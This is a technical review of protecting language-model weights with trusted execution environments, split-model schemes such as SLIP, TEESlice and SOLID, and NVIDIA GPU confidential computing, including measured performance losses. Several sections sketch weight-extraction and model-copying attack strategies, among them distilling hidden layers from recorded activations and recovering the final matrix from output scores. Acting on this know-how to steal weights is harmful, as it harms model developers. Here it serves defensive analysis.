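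TEEs with gigabytes of memory could store more masks, but mixing *K* masks takes *K* × (14,336 + 4,096) multiplications per row. At about 3,200 masks, this is as many multiplications as calculating the effect of a fresh mask. Even then, more than 11,000 of the 14,336 dimensions would still be exposed.

### SLIP

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) hides the weights differently, by splitting selected matrices into two parts that add up to the original. The trusted side, which could be a cloud server or a TEE, keeps each matrix's strongest directions, found by singular value decomposition. The untrusted device gets the rest. With 50 directions hidden in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the trusted side does about 2% of the arithmetic for that matrix.

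The model depends heavily on its hidden part. Removing fewer than ten directions from a suitable matrix in a single layer raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from around 10 to the thousands. Refael and colleagues then tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2, a small language model, by training it on a public dataset. The repair failed when they had sent 92% to 97.5% of the computation to the device.

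SLIP protects its traffic with fresh masks, and Jain and colleagues prove that the masked traffic reveals nothing to a device that follows the protocol. Their proof also assumes a safe split, which they define as one where an attacker who holds the exposed part and can query the model does about as well as one who can only query it. Nobody has proved that SLIP's split is safe in this sense. Refael and colleagues call its safety a hypothesis and support it with their repair experiments.

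Those experiments leave two obvious approaches untested. An attacker with a public checkpoint could fill the gaps with the corresponding directions from the public model. An attacker could also use the exposed matrix to narrow down the hidden directions, which must be at right angles to the exposed ones. Refael and colleagues show that hiding only one direction fails for this reason. With 50 hidden directions, the same constraint would leave roughly 2,500 unknown numbers in each square matrix instead of 16.8 million. It is unknown whether an attacker could recover them from the model's answers.

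SLIP's estimates of its overhead are also too low. Refael and colleagues simulated a simplified Llama 2 with 70 of its 224 matrices split between a device and the cloud. They put the total delay at 222 milliseconds and the cloud's share of the arithmetic at 1.5%. These figures leave out calculating the effects of fresh masks in advance, which would be about 31% of the model's arithmetic if each of the 70 matrices needs a full multiplication per token. They instead include the work of mixing 50 noise vectors, which looks very much like the shortcut that Saini and colleagues broke, so the security proof and the overhead estimates seem to describe different systems.

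The simulated network time is 71 milliseconds, which is supposed to include more than data transfer. But in the simplified model each of the 70 matrices needs its own round trip, and at the assumed network delay of 35 milliseconds the round trips would take about 2.5 seconds in total. Putting the trusted side in a TEE on the same machine would remove most of that delay, but the TEE would then need a supply of fresh masks.

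## What changes when the model has no public starting version

Most of the schemes and attacks described so far concern a private fine-tune of a public checkpoint. The most expensive models are not built from a public checkpoint, so their developers cannot use the most efficient defence, and attackers cannot use several of their best methods.

### TEESlice and its public backbone

TEESlice is efficient because it starts from a public checkpoint. Li and colleagues freeze this public network, which they call the backbone, attach small pieces called slices, and train only the slices on the private data. Each slice carries signals from one backbone layer to another at most two layers later, and is about 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds.

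The first version has too many slices for a TEE, so the developer also trains an importance score for each one. The developer then deletes the least important slices, retrains the rest and repeats, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of an ordinary private model's. When the finished model runs, the TEE computes the slices and the backbone's activations. The GPU does the backbone's large multiplications on data hidden from it by one-time masks.

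Across the 20 combinations of image model and dataset, TEESlice left an average of 3.44% of the arithmetic in the TEE. Li and colleagues describe the saving as tenfold, but its size depends on the attack. Older schemes needed 82% to 97% to defend against copying, so the saving there is larger. It can be smaller for membership inference, where shielding deep layers needed only about 21%. Stolen copies scored 1.32 times the black-box baseline on average, compared with 3.85 times for the best older scheme, and membership inference did no better than guessing. Li and colleagues also raised the attacker's query limit on CIFAR-100 from fewer than 500 to 30,000 and found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and a fully hidden model.

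The private models generally lost little accuracy, though ResNet34 fell from 81.00% to 76.53% on CIFAR-100. The private replacement for ResNet18 processed 46.63 images a second on that dataset, about six times as many as the TEE alone and about a sixth as many as the unprotected GPU.

### Adapters on a transformer

For language models, the obvious slices are adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method of fine-tuning with little computation, leaves a large matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside it. *A* has *n* rows and *r* columns, *B* has *r* rows and *n* columns, and the layer computes

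*XW* + *XAB*

All the private knowledge is then in *A* and *B*. With *n* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, an adapter has 131,072 weights, under 1% as many as the matrix it modifies. Two adapters in every layer of a 32-layer model would take about 17 MB at 16 bits per weight, which could fit in the secure memory of some phones.

Li and colleagues keep such adapters in the TEE. They delete the adapters whose weights have the smallest total absolute value, then retrain the rest. Their "large language model" test used four Vision Transformers, which are image classifiers rather than language models. They put rank-4 adapters on the query and value matrices, with 24 adapters in each of the two smaller models and 48 in each of the two larger ones. CIFAR-100 was the hardest of their three datasets.

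| Vision Transformer | Original accuracy | Accuracy with pruned adapters | Adapters' share of the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.40% | 89.03% | 0.096% |
| ViT-B/32 | 90.72% | 90.31% | 0.112% |
| ViT-L/16 | 92.83% | 92.16% | 0.102% |
| ViT-L/32 | 92.28% | 91.50% | 0.090% |

(The paper's heading has the two models in the opposite order, but its cost figures and discussion only make sense this way round.)

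Across the three datasets, the adapters accounted for 0.089% of the arithmetic on average, and accuracy fell by about 0.2%. Li and colleagues did not attack these models, so the results show only that useful adapters can be tiny. They did attack BART, a small language model, and the copy averaged 55.49% against TEESlice, slightly below the black-box baseline.

The 0.089% figure leaves out the masks, which an adapter needs. Without them, an attacker could read a layer's input *X* and output *XW* + *XAB* on the accelerator. Since *W* is public, the attacker could then subtract *XW* and solve for *AB* using simultaneous equations. For a layer 4,096 wide, about 4,096 tokens of text, or a few pages, would be enough.

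TEESlice prevents this by masking everything the GPU receives. Like TransLinkGuard's one-time pad, this requires calculating the masks' effects in advance, but TEESlice must do so for every weight matrix. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, these results would take up about 5.5 MB per token at 4 bytes a number. Preparing them at the single-threaded speed that Saini and colleagues measured would take a little over eight seconds per token. The adapters need very little secure memory, but masking the data sent to the GPU takes as much arithmetic as running the whole public model.

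Attention adds a further difficulty. The GPU has to multiply queries *q* by keys *k*, and both depend on the user's text. With masks *r* and *s*, the product expands to

(*q* + *r*)(*k* + *s*) = *qk* + *qs* + *rk* + *rs*

The TEE can compute only *rs* in advance. Calculating the two middle terms takes it about as much work as the multiplication that was meant to be offloaded. Li and colleagues propose a substitute form of attention that multiplies by fixed weights instead, and they train the model to use it wherever it does little harm. For their transformer results, they do not report how many attention steps the substitute replaced. If the substitute's weights were trained on the private data, the GPU would hold private weights again, which TEESlice was designed to avoid.

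### When the backbone is the secret

In a model trained from scratch, TEESlice has no layer that it can safely give to the GPU. One-time masks hide the data, but the GPU still needs a readable copy of each matrix it multiplies by. This is harmless for a fine-tune of a public model, because anyone can already download those matrices, but it would let an attacker copy a frontier model's secret weights.

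The developer could use another company's open model as the backbone and train slices to imitate the frontier model. TEESlice did something similar for image classification, using a single ResNet18 backbone to replace networks as different as AlexNet and VGG19. But a network pre-trained on ImageNet probably already has most of what it needs to classify small images. A rank-4 adapter on a 768 × 768 matrix has 6,144 parameters, while the matrix has 589,824. Slices that small seem unlikely to hold everything that a frontier training run adds to an open model, and slices large enough to hold it would exceed the TEE's budget. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not test a backbone much weaker than the model it had to imitate.

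A developer could also expose its own previous model as the backbone and keep only the improvements in the TEE. This would amount to publishing the previous model, which might be acceptable if that model is old. But the method works only if the new model equals the old one plus a compact set of changes, and a model trained from scratch does not.

A TEE can still protect an adapter when the base model is secret. For example, a partner could fine-tune a frontier model on confidential records and keep the adapter in the TEE. This protects the partner's data but does not help protect the frontier weights.

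### Substitutes for the missing checkpoint

The lack of a public starting version also hinders attackers, because ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio need the checkpoint from which the private model was fine-tuned. Liu and colleagues tried an unrelated GPT-2 with ArrowRevelio, and it did not help.

That result is relevant to the most obvious substitute, an open model from the same developer. Several companies publish smaller versions of their private models, often with a similar architecture and training data. But two networks that start from different random numbers develop their internal features in different orders and directions, even when they end up behaving alike. A sibling model should therefore be no more useful than the unrelated GPT-2, unless the developer made one from the other by pruning or further training. No experiment has tested this on a real pair of open and private models.

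A leaked or stolen older version of the same model is a more serious threat. Developers can make several releases by continuing to train one pre-trained base, making each release a fine-tune of that base. A thief who had the base could use it just as existing attacks use a public checkpoint. How well this would work depends on how far the later training moved the columns, which the experiments on lightly fine-tuned models do not measure. A single leak could therefore weaken the disguise on every later model in the same family, so a developer would have to keep old checkpoints secret for as long as models trained from them were in use.

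A third possibility needs no related model. Collapse, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, turns to the public checkpoint only in its last stage, after it has aligned several disguised versions of a matrix and removed the low-rank masks. For a model trained from scratch, the attacker would then have

(*W* + *S*)*D*

with its columns in an unknown order, where *S* changes a few weights and *D* multiplies each column by an unknown number.

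For a matrix with 4,096 columns, the column order amounts to about 5 kilobytes of information, and there are 4,096 scales. These secrets now protect 16.8 million weights. A small secret can be secure, as encryption keys are, but an attacker might be able to tell from a partly reassembled network that a guess is nearly right, which isn't possible with a good key. The attacker also doesn't need the original order, because renumbering the neurons of a feed-forward network doesn't change its behaviour as long as the matrices before and after them use the same numbering. The attacker still has to work out which columns of one matrix belong with which rows of the next.

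Training could probably adjust the scales, which can change in small steps, but it is poorly suited to finding an order. An attacker might look for clues in the traffic between the TEE and the accelerator. Zhou and colleagues did not try any of this, so whether the last stage of Collapse can work without a checkpoint is still unknown.

If the keys never change, an attacker can't collect several versions on one phone. But if each phone has its own keys, someone who buys four phones has four versions, and if all the phones share the same keys, anyone who extracts them from one phone can unlock the weights on the rest. The same reasoning applies to servers that a developer places with several partners, if the partners pool what they record. This follows from how Collapse works, although Zhou and colleagues considered a single device. Wider matrices should not stop the alignment stage either.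 The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of columns, so a matrix with 4,096 columns would need about 28 times as many as one with 768.

Against the attack on reused random masks, finally, a developer gains nothing from having kept a model's earlier versions private.

### Hiding the first layers of a 70-billion-parameter model

*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for partitioning a model trained from scratch. It considers organisations that want to run a language model on their own premises, so they can keep their data private and fine-tune the model for their own work. The proposed system, SOLID, hides a few layers in secure hardware and gives the customer the rest, unencrypted and open to further training.

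The experiments tested this on models of up to 70 billion parameters, far larger than those in most research on split models. The attacker has every exposed layer, fills the hidden ones with random weights, and trains the result on 51,000 examples, half from MMLU (exam questions) and half from Alpaca (instructions and answers). The "protected" models are public, including the chat version of Llama 2 70B, but the attacker does not use the public copy of the hidden layers. The experiments therefore reasonably simulate an attack on a model trained from scratch. They are much weaker evidence about fine-tunes, where an attacker could fill in the hidden layers with the public ones.

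The table gives the copy's score as a percentage of the original's, averaged over benchmarks of reasoning, reading, knowledge, programming and mathematics.

| What the secure hardware hides | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 77.9% | 86.5% | 73.7% | 88.9% |
| First layer or first few layers (SOLID) | 21.9% | 25.3% | 22.5% | 23.9% |
| All except the first six layers, with noise added to the output | 21.8% | 24.4% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
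| Every layer | 22.8% | 25.9% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

Hiding the last layer, as DarkneTZ does, fails here as it did on image models. For the largest model, the copy kept 96.7% of the original's score on MMLU and 79.6% on school mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter Llama's copy even beat the original on MMLU, probably because the attacker had trained it on MMLU questions. Hiding the first layers did as well as hiding all of them. In the 70-billion-parameter model, that meant keeping back one or two of the 80 layers. (Huang and colleagues give the share of hidden weights as 1.25% in their text and 2.5% in a table.)

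A plausible explanation for the difference is that each layer works on the output of the layers before it. When only the last layer is missing, the other 79 still compute the right numbers, and the replacement only has to turn them into words. When the first layers are missing, every exposed layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, so its output is wrong even though its weights are correct.

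The depth at which hiding a layer stops working well varies between models. Huang and colleagues hid one layer at a time in the 7-billion-parameter Llama and found strong protection up to about the fourteenth layer, while hiding later layers allowed better copies. In Phi-2, where they hid two layers at a time, only the first position worked. As with the image classifiers, a developer could not assume that a setting found on one model would hold for another.

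The memory use and slowdown are also manageable. Two layers of the 70-billion-parameter model hold about 1.7 billion weights, or 3.4 GB at 16 bits each, which is too much for TrustZone but fits easily in a confidential virtual machine. If a TEE is thirty times slower than a GPU and the exposed layers run on two GPUs, the model would take about 2.5 times as long as it would without protection. Customers also keep most of their ability to adapt the model. On six tasks, including law, medicine and finance, fine-tuning under SOLID came within 4% of fine-tuning the whole model. Hiding more layers made fine-tuning less effective. As the number of hidden layers in the smaller Llama rose from one to five, its accuracy after fine-tuning for mathematics fell from 29% to 21%.

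### The price of relearning the hidden part

Huang and colleagues choose how many layers to hide without running any attack. They replace the first *l* layers with random weights and measure the model's average error in predicting text, which they call its distillation difficulty, *DD*(*l*). They then hide the smallest number of layers for which

*DD*(*l*) ≥ 0.95 × *DD*(all layers)

The aim is to find the point where losing *l* layers does nearly as much damage as losing all of them. Measuring this takes 1,500 text samples and three sets of random weights, which is far less work than attacking every possible setting.

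*DD* describes the model before the attacker has trained it. To justify this, Huang and colleagues argue that training barely changes the weights of a very large network when the dataset is small compared with the number of weights. That may be right for 51,000 examples, but an attacker with much more data would change the weights further, and the formula doesn't include the amount of data. *DD* therefore measures how far behind the attacker starts, but doesn't estimate how much training it would take to catch up.

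The 51,000 examples are very little training data for a language model. If they average 300 tokens each, they contain about 15 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion, over a hundred thousand times as many. A rival company or a state that wanted a frontier model would be unlikely to stop at 15 million tokens, but all three attacks that Huang and colleagues tried used the same 51,000 examples, so none tested a larger amount.

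Such an attacker would also have better training data than the model's written answers. The exposed layers run on ordinary chips, so the machine's owner can record exactly what the hidden layers pass to them. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, that is 8,192 numbers for every token. The attacker can train the two replacement layers to reproduce these numbers from the records alone, without running the other 78 layers.

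At 100 tokens a second, one machine would produce roughly 3 billion tokens of records in a year, about two hundred times the data in the experiments. Training 1.7 billion weights on those records would take around 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. A modern data-centre GPU could do that in a day or two. Collecting the records would therefore take much longer than the training, so a developer could slow the attacker down more by limiting how fast the TEE answers than by hiding another layer. It is unknown whether 3 billion tokens would be enough. Early layers might be easy to imitate closely, or small errors in them might still corrupt everything the later layers compute.

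Random weights are also the worst starting point for an attacker, who could instead start with the early layers of an open model and add a small matrix to convert between the two models' widths. This might shorten the training considerably, because early layers in different language models probably do similar things, such as combining the parts of a word. Nobody has published a test of this against SOLID.

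Huang and colleagues have shown that an attacker with a modest budget gets nothing useful from a 70-billion-parameter model's weights if the first layers are missing. That is a strong result for a method that hides so little, and the method would probably deter a customer's curious employee. But when a model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, the relevant attacker can spend a small fraction of that sum on relearning the missing fortieth of the weights. An experiment with 51,000 examples cannot rule out that this would be enough.

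### Leakage through the answers

Even if the shielding were perfect, an attacker could still see the model's answers, and a language model's output gives an attacker more information than a classifier's label does.

Some of the model's weights can leak through its output scores. The last step in a language model multiplies a row of *h* numbers by a final matrix to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, *h* is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 entries. An attacker who collects the full row of scores for each of 10,000 prompts will find that only 8,192 of the rows are linearly independent, because each is a mixture of the final matrix's 8,192 rows. Counting the independent rows reveals *h*, the model's width. The rows also reveal the final matrix, except for an unknown 8,192 × 8,192 matrix that mixes its rows.

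In 2024, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final matrix of two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage, through the company's public interface. The attack cost less than $20 and revealed that the models were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. The final matrix is a small part of a model (about 0.4% of the weights in the 70-billion-parameter Llama), and the method cannot recover earlier layers because they contain non-linear steps that its algebra cannot undo. A developer can make the attack much harder by returning only text and keeping the scores in the TEE. Under SOLID, the customer already holds the last layers and doesn't need the attack to get the matrix.

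Imitating the model's behaviour is a larger concern. Huang and colleagues' experiment with every layer hidden offers limited reassurance, because the copy had learned almost nothing. For the largest model, the copy reached only 22.8% of the original's average score. It scored close to zero on factual recall, programming and mathematics, and most of its remaining score came from multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. On MMLU, which has four options per question, it reached 36.5% of the original's score. Pure guessing would give that result if the original answered about 68% of the questions correctly.

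A copy that starts from random weights is a poor guide to what an imitator could do, because anyone imitating a frontier model would start from the best open model they could get and train it on the frontier model's answers. Even one of Huang and colleagues' smaller test models, such as Mistral 7B, would have been a far better starting point than random weights for imitating the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The black-box baseline for a model trained from scratch should therefore be at least as high as the best open model's performance, and it will rise whenever somebody publishes a better one.

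How much an imitator gains from a model's answers depends on the task and on how many answers it collects. In Zhou and colleagues' classification tests, an attacker who saw no private weights reached just over two thirds of the accuracy of one who stole the unprotected weights. Each tested model was fine-tuned for one narrow task, whereas a general-purpose model has far more abilities to imitate.

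Hiding the weights protects only the part of a model's ability that an attacker cannot reproduce by imitating it, and that part may be small if the model is barely better than open ones. A developer running the model on its own servers can notice an account that sends millions of questions and close it. If the model runs on a customer's premises or a phone, the developer cannot see the queries. The TEE could count them, but the count is useful only if the machine's owner cannot reset it.

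## Running a whole model inside protected GPUs

A split model has to send its heaviest arithmetic to a chip that the attacker can read. GPU confidential computing extends the protected area to that chip, so the whole model can run there undisguised and the machine's owner sees only encrypted traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version with its Hopper generation of data-centre GPUs. The best known of these is the H100.

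The GPU also needs a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), which recommends SEV-SNP. A confidential virtual machine on that CPU runs the software that controls the GPU. The hypervisor assigns entire GPUs to this virtual machine, and no other virtual machine shares them.

### From power-on to the first token

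NVIDIA describes the mechanism only in outline and keeps most of the firmware closed. Gu and colleagues worked out much of the rest by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's driver and an H100 and comparing them with the company's patents.

When the GPU starts, a small security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the one after it, so firmware that an administrator has altered won't run. In confidential mode, the GPU also uses a firewall to block the host, which could otherwise read the GPU's memory and many of its control registers, which hold settings. With the mode on, Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million register addresses, and 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned a value, and NVIDIA does not publish what they control.

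Next, the driver in the confidential virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a secret number. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which keeps the number secret even if an eavesdropper sees every message between them. From this number they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100.

The virtual machine also needs proof that it is connected to a genuine GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU. The GPU derives another key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses it to sign a report. The checking software follows a chain of certificates back to NVIDIA, checks with an NVIDIA server that none has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The processor produces a separate report on the virtual machine. A developer needs both reports, because a genuine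 GPU gives little protection if the host can read the virtual machine that controls it.

The weights arrive on the server as an encrypted file. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the decryption key goes to the virtual machine only after a remote service has checked the evidence from both chips. NVIDIA's design for protected software containers uses a key broker, a separate service that holds the key until the evidence passes the check.

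The developer also has to approve the software inside the virtual machine. The hardware keeps the host out but doesn't restrict the virtual machine's own administrator. A customer who can log in as administrator can copy the weights once the key arrives. The developer should therefore release the key only to a fixed software image that doesn't allow this login.

After the virtual machine decrypts the weights file in its private memory, the driver encrypts the weights again with one of the agreed keys and places them in the bounce buffer, a shared area that the host can see. The GPU copies the encrypted data across the PCIe connection, decrypts it, and checks an authentication tag that reveals any alteration. Both sides count their messages, so a host that replays an old one causes an error. Prompts and replies are transferred in the same way.

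The weights sit unencrypted in a protected region of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU needs its code and data in plaintext, though some descriptions of the technology suggest that the weights remain encrypted even there. On the H100, the memory chips are in the same package as the processor, so no exposed wires on the circuit board carry this plaintext. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model. Since the GPU works on ordinary numbers, it does the arithmetic at full speed, with no mask to remove afterwards.

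### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Hopper offers two protected modes. One joins a single GPU to a confidential virtual machine. The other, called Protected PCIe, joins all eight GPUs in a server, but NVIDIA removed encryption from the traffic between them to improve performance. The links between GPUs carry mostly intermediate results, since the weights arrive over PCIe. But someone who could record enough of a layer's inputs and outputs might be able to solve for its weights, as with the unmasked adapters discussed earlier.

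The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Its successor, Rubin, extends protection to a full rack.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Eight GPUs | Unencrypted | Available |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Eight GPUs | Encrypted | Available |
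| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Encrypted | First customer systems due in autumn 2026 |

Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe a faster route for Blackwell, in which the GPU reads the virtual machine's memory directly, without a bounce buffer, and the hardware encrypts the connection. This route needs support from the processor, the GPU and the software. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's drivers still offered only the bounce buffer, and that Linux first gained support for the direct route in February 2026.

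Blackwell's protected mode is already in commercial use. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in March that it had verified a production deployment on eight-GPU B200 servers. A month later, IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reported that Google was previewing its Gemini models on protected Blackwell GPUs at customers' sites. NVIDIA also says that Dell and SpaceXAI use Blackwell's protection for proprietary weights on customers' premises. These are company announcements, not independent tests, but they show that some frontier developers already rely on this method outside their own data centres.

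NVIDIA announced the Rubin rack in January 2026, according to VentureBeat. Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported that it was entering volume production by June. CoreWeave, another cloud company, expects a smaller eight-GPU Rubin server in the last quarter of 2026. It plans to offer the protected mode first on selected bare-metal machines, which a customer rents whole.

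There is much less evidence for chips from other makers. Gu and colleagues cite research designs for Graphcore's IPUs, for neural processing units and for GPUs on Arm systems. None of the performance figures below come from AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer whose model runs only on those chips would have to establish what protection they offer before relying on it. Google makes its own accelerators, but the protected Gemini service in the April announcement runs on NVIDIA's.

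### The cost of launching work

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of Blackwell. It reports a performance loss of about 1% to 3% for well-configured serving and 30% to 40% for unmodified serving software. Asad and Grunseid ran each test with protection on and off, using the same disks and the same server, which had two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the loss being low.

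Much of the difference comes from how often the processor gives the GPU a new piece of work. Each such launch took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the commands are encrypted too. The added time for one step of text generation is therefore roughly

added time = number of launches × 12 microseconds

With vLLM, a widely used serving program, a step involved about 185 launches. When eight requests ran together on a 9-billion-parameter model, each step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, and throughput fell by a third. The added time barely changes with the number of users sharing a step, so a busier server loses a smaller percentage. Asad and Grunseid project a loss of about 15% at production loads.

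Software can avoid most of these launches by recording a sequence of operations and replaying it with one command. In a synthetic test, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long when the processor launched every operation separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it replayed a complete recording.

A second software problem causes a larger slowdown. After each step, the GPU sends the newly chosen tokens back to the processor. SGLang, another serving program, normally starts the next step during this copy. In protected mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. For an 8-billion-parameter model serving 64 requests at once, throughput fell 39%, from 11,137 tokens a second to 6,805.

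Moving the copy to a separate thread removed nearly all of this loss. In the main test, on a 72-billion-parameter model, the loss stayed below 1% at every load. Across ten combinations of prompt and reply length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. The larger model would have been less sensitive to a fixed delay even without the fix, so comparing its loss with the smaller model's 39% overstates the benefit. But Asad and Grunseid report that the fix cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed.

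### The cost of encrypting traffic between GPUs

Spreading a model over several GPUs adds a further slowdown that better software can reduce but not remove. Encryption lowered the bandwidth of direct transfers between GPUs by 11% to 18% and made small writes from one GPU to another take about four times as long. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for operations that combine results from all the GPUs, but the speeds in their table imply 13% to 16%.

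The effect on users depends on the share of time the GPUs spend exchanging data. Reading a prompt requires large exchanges because the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once, while generating a reply requires only a small exchange per token. Asad and Grunseid measured the effect with MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for any one token. They ran it on eight GPUs with 1,024-token prompts and 32 simultaneous requests.

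| Length of reply | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

Each row comes from a single run, and results varied by about two percentage points between runs. In two sets of five repeated runs, the loss for the longest replies was 2.8% and 3.6%. The headline figure of 1% to 3% therefore applies to replies of about 1,500 words. A chatbot that mostly gives short answers would probably lose around 10% or more on this configuration.

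Using four GPUs instead of eight cut the loss for the longest replies to 1.5%, and the model still produced 94% as many tokens a second. Not dividing the attention calculation between GPUs also helped. With that arrangement, the loss for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was 11.1% for 4,000-token prompts and 1.9% for 32,000-token ones.

NVIDIA tested the same Qwen model on a server with B300 GPUs, a later version of Blackwell. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 combinations of load and prompt length, averaging 3.9%. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is close to the best of these results. Both companies want the slowdown to look small, but they published their configurations in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

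Training involves more traffic between GPUs. Under protection, each training step took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of about the same size. Asad and Grunseid summarise the slowdown as 10% to 13%, but that range leaves out a test with 8-bit arithmetic, in which each step took 24% longer. These figures matter to a customer who wants to fine-tune a protected model, because the weights would have to stay inside the virtual machine throughout.

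### Why the H100 studies found larger losses

Two studies of the H100 report bigger losses, but they measured different things. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), one GPU served three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It could hold only one at a time in this setup, so it repeatedly swapped models. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, so protection cut it by 31% to 41%. When requests had to finish within 40 seconds, about 50% did so in protected mode and 70% in normal mode.

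Almost all of this difference came from loading. Once a model was in the GPU, it processed requests at the same rate in both modes. Replies were only 50 tokens long, so the GPU spent less than half its time generating text even without protection. The result is a good guide for a service that keeps switching models, but a server that runs one frontier model for weeks would load it only once.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Mozilla-owned Anonym kept a single model loaded on one H100 in Google's cloud. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, calculated as a share of the slower, protected speed. As a share of normal speed, the measure used in the Blackwell studies, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

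They also found that the wait for the first token rose by 22% and 28%. But the average wait for Mistral-7B was 280 seconds even without protection, which suggests that requests were waiting in a long queue. Judging by the timings, replies were about 1,000 tokens long, so keeping up with ten requests a second would have required roughly seven times as much text as the GPU could produce. A test on an overloaded server shows how much capacity protection takes away, but gives little indication of the delay it would add on a server with spare capacity.

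Wang, Waqas and Smith did not investigate why throughput was lower. They used only one GPU, so encrypted traffic between GPUs cannot explain it. The most likely causes are the overhead of launches and the blocked copying of tokens, since Asad and Grunseid found similar or larger losses from them on a newer GPU with unmodified software. If so, the same software fixes might help the H100. The study also ran with Secure Boot switched off in the virtual machine, which a developer protecting weights would probably want on.

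| Study | Hardware | Task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Switching between three small models | 31–41% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 | One model, overloaded server | 15–17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified software | 8-billion-parameter model | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, fixed software | 72-billion-parameter model | Usually about 1% or less |
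| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, fixed software | 229-billion-parameter model | About 3% for long replies, 14% for short ones |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, fixed software | 397-billion-parameter model | 1–7.5% |

### A trillion parameters on one server

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. Asad and Grunseid found 183 GB of usable memory on each B200, with or without protection, apart from a fixed 0.7 GB that the protected mode reserves. The number of GPUs needed just to hold the weights is

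1,000 ÷ 183 = 5.5, so six GPUs

Six GPUs have 1,098 GB of memory in total, which leaves 98 GB for everything else. Eight have 1,464 GB, which leaves 464 GB, so the model fits comfortably on a single eight-GPU server inside one confidential virtual machine.

The spare memory mainly holds the keys and values that attention needs for earlier tokens in each conversation. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 stores about 0.5 MB of these per token at 16 bits a number, based on its published dimensions. If the larger model needed the same amount, 464 GB would hold about 900,000 tokens, or 900 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. Six GPUs would have room for about 190,000 tokens.

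Loading is slower than normal because one processor core does all the encryption for each GPU. At about 10 GB a second per GPU, eight GPUs can each load their 125 GB share in 12.5 seconds. Asad and Grunseid give a lower speed elsewhere in their paper, 3.5 GB a second, at which loading would take 36 seconds. Without protection, they measured 51.6 GB a second, at which it would take 2.4 seconds. In practice the disks may be slower than any of these speeds, since loading eight GPUs at 10 GB a second requires 80 GB a second in total. Even a few minutes of loading would matter little, because the model then stays in memory.

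None of these studies measured a trillion-parameter model. The closest test used the 397-billion-parameter Qwen, which also uses one byte per parameter and activates 17 billion parameters per token. A trillion-parameter mixture of experts would follow the same pattern, with losses that depend on how much of each step is taken up by traffic between GPUs. The range measured so far, from about 1% for long replies to 14% for short ones, is a reasonable first estimate. Losses could be higher for a model that sends many small messages between its experts, because encryption slows small messages the most.

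Whether one server is enough depends on the model's precision. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model takes 2,000 GB and needs 11 GPUs, so it would have to run on two servers. Servers normally exchange data between GPUs by remote direct memory access, in which the network card reads the GPU's memory without involving the processor. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's protected mode blocks this, so the data has to go from the first GPU to its processor, across the network to the other processor, and then to the second GPU, with encryption on the way.

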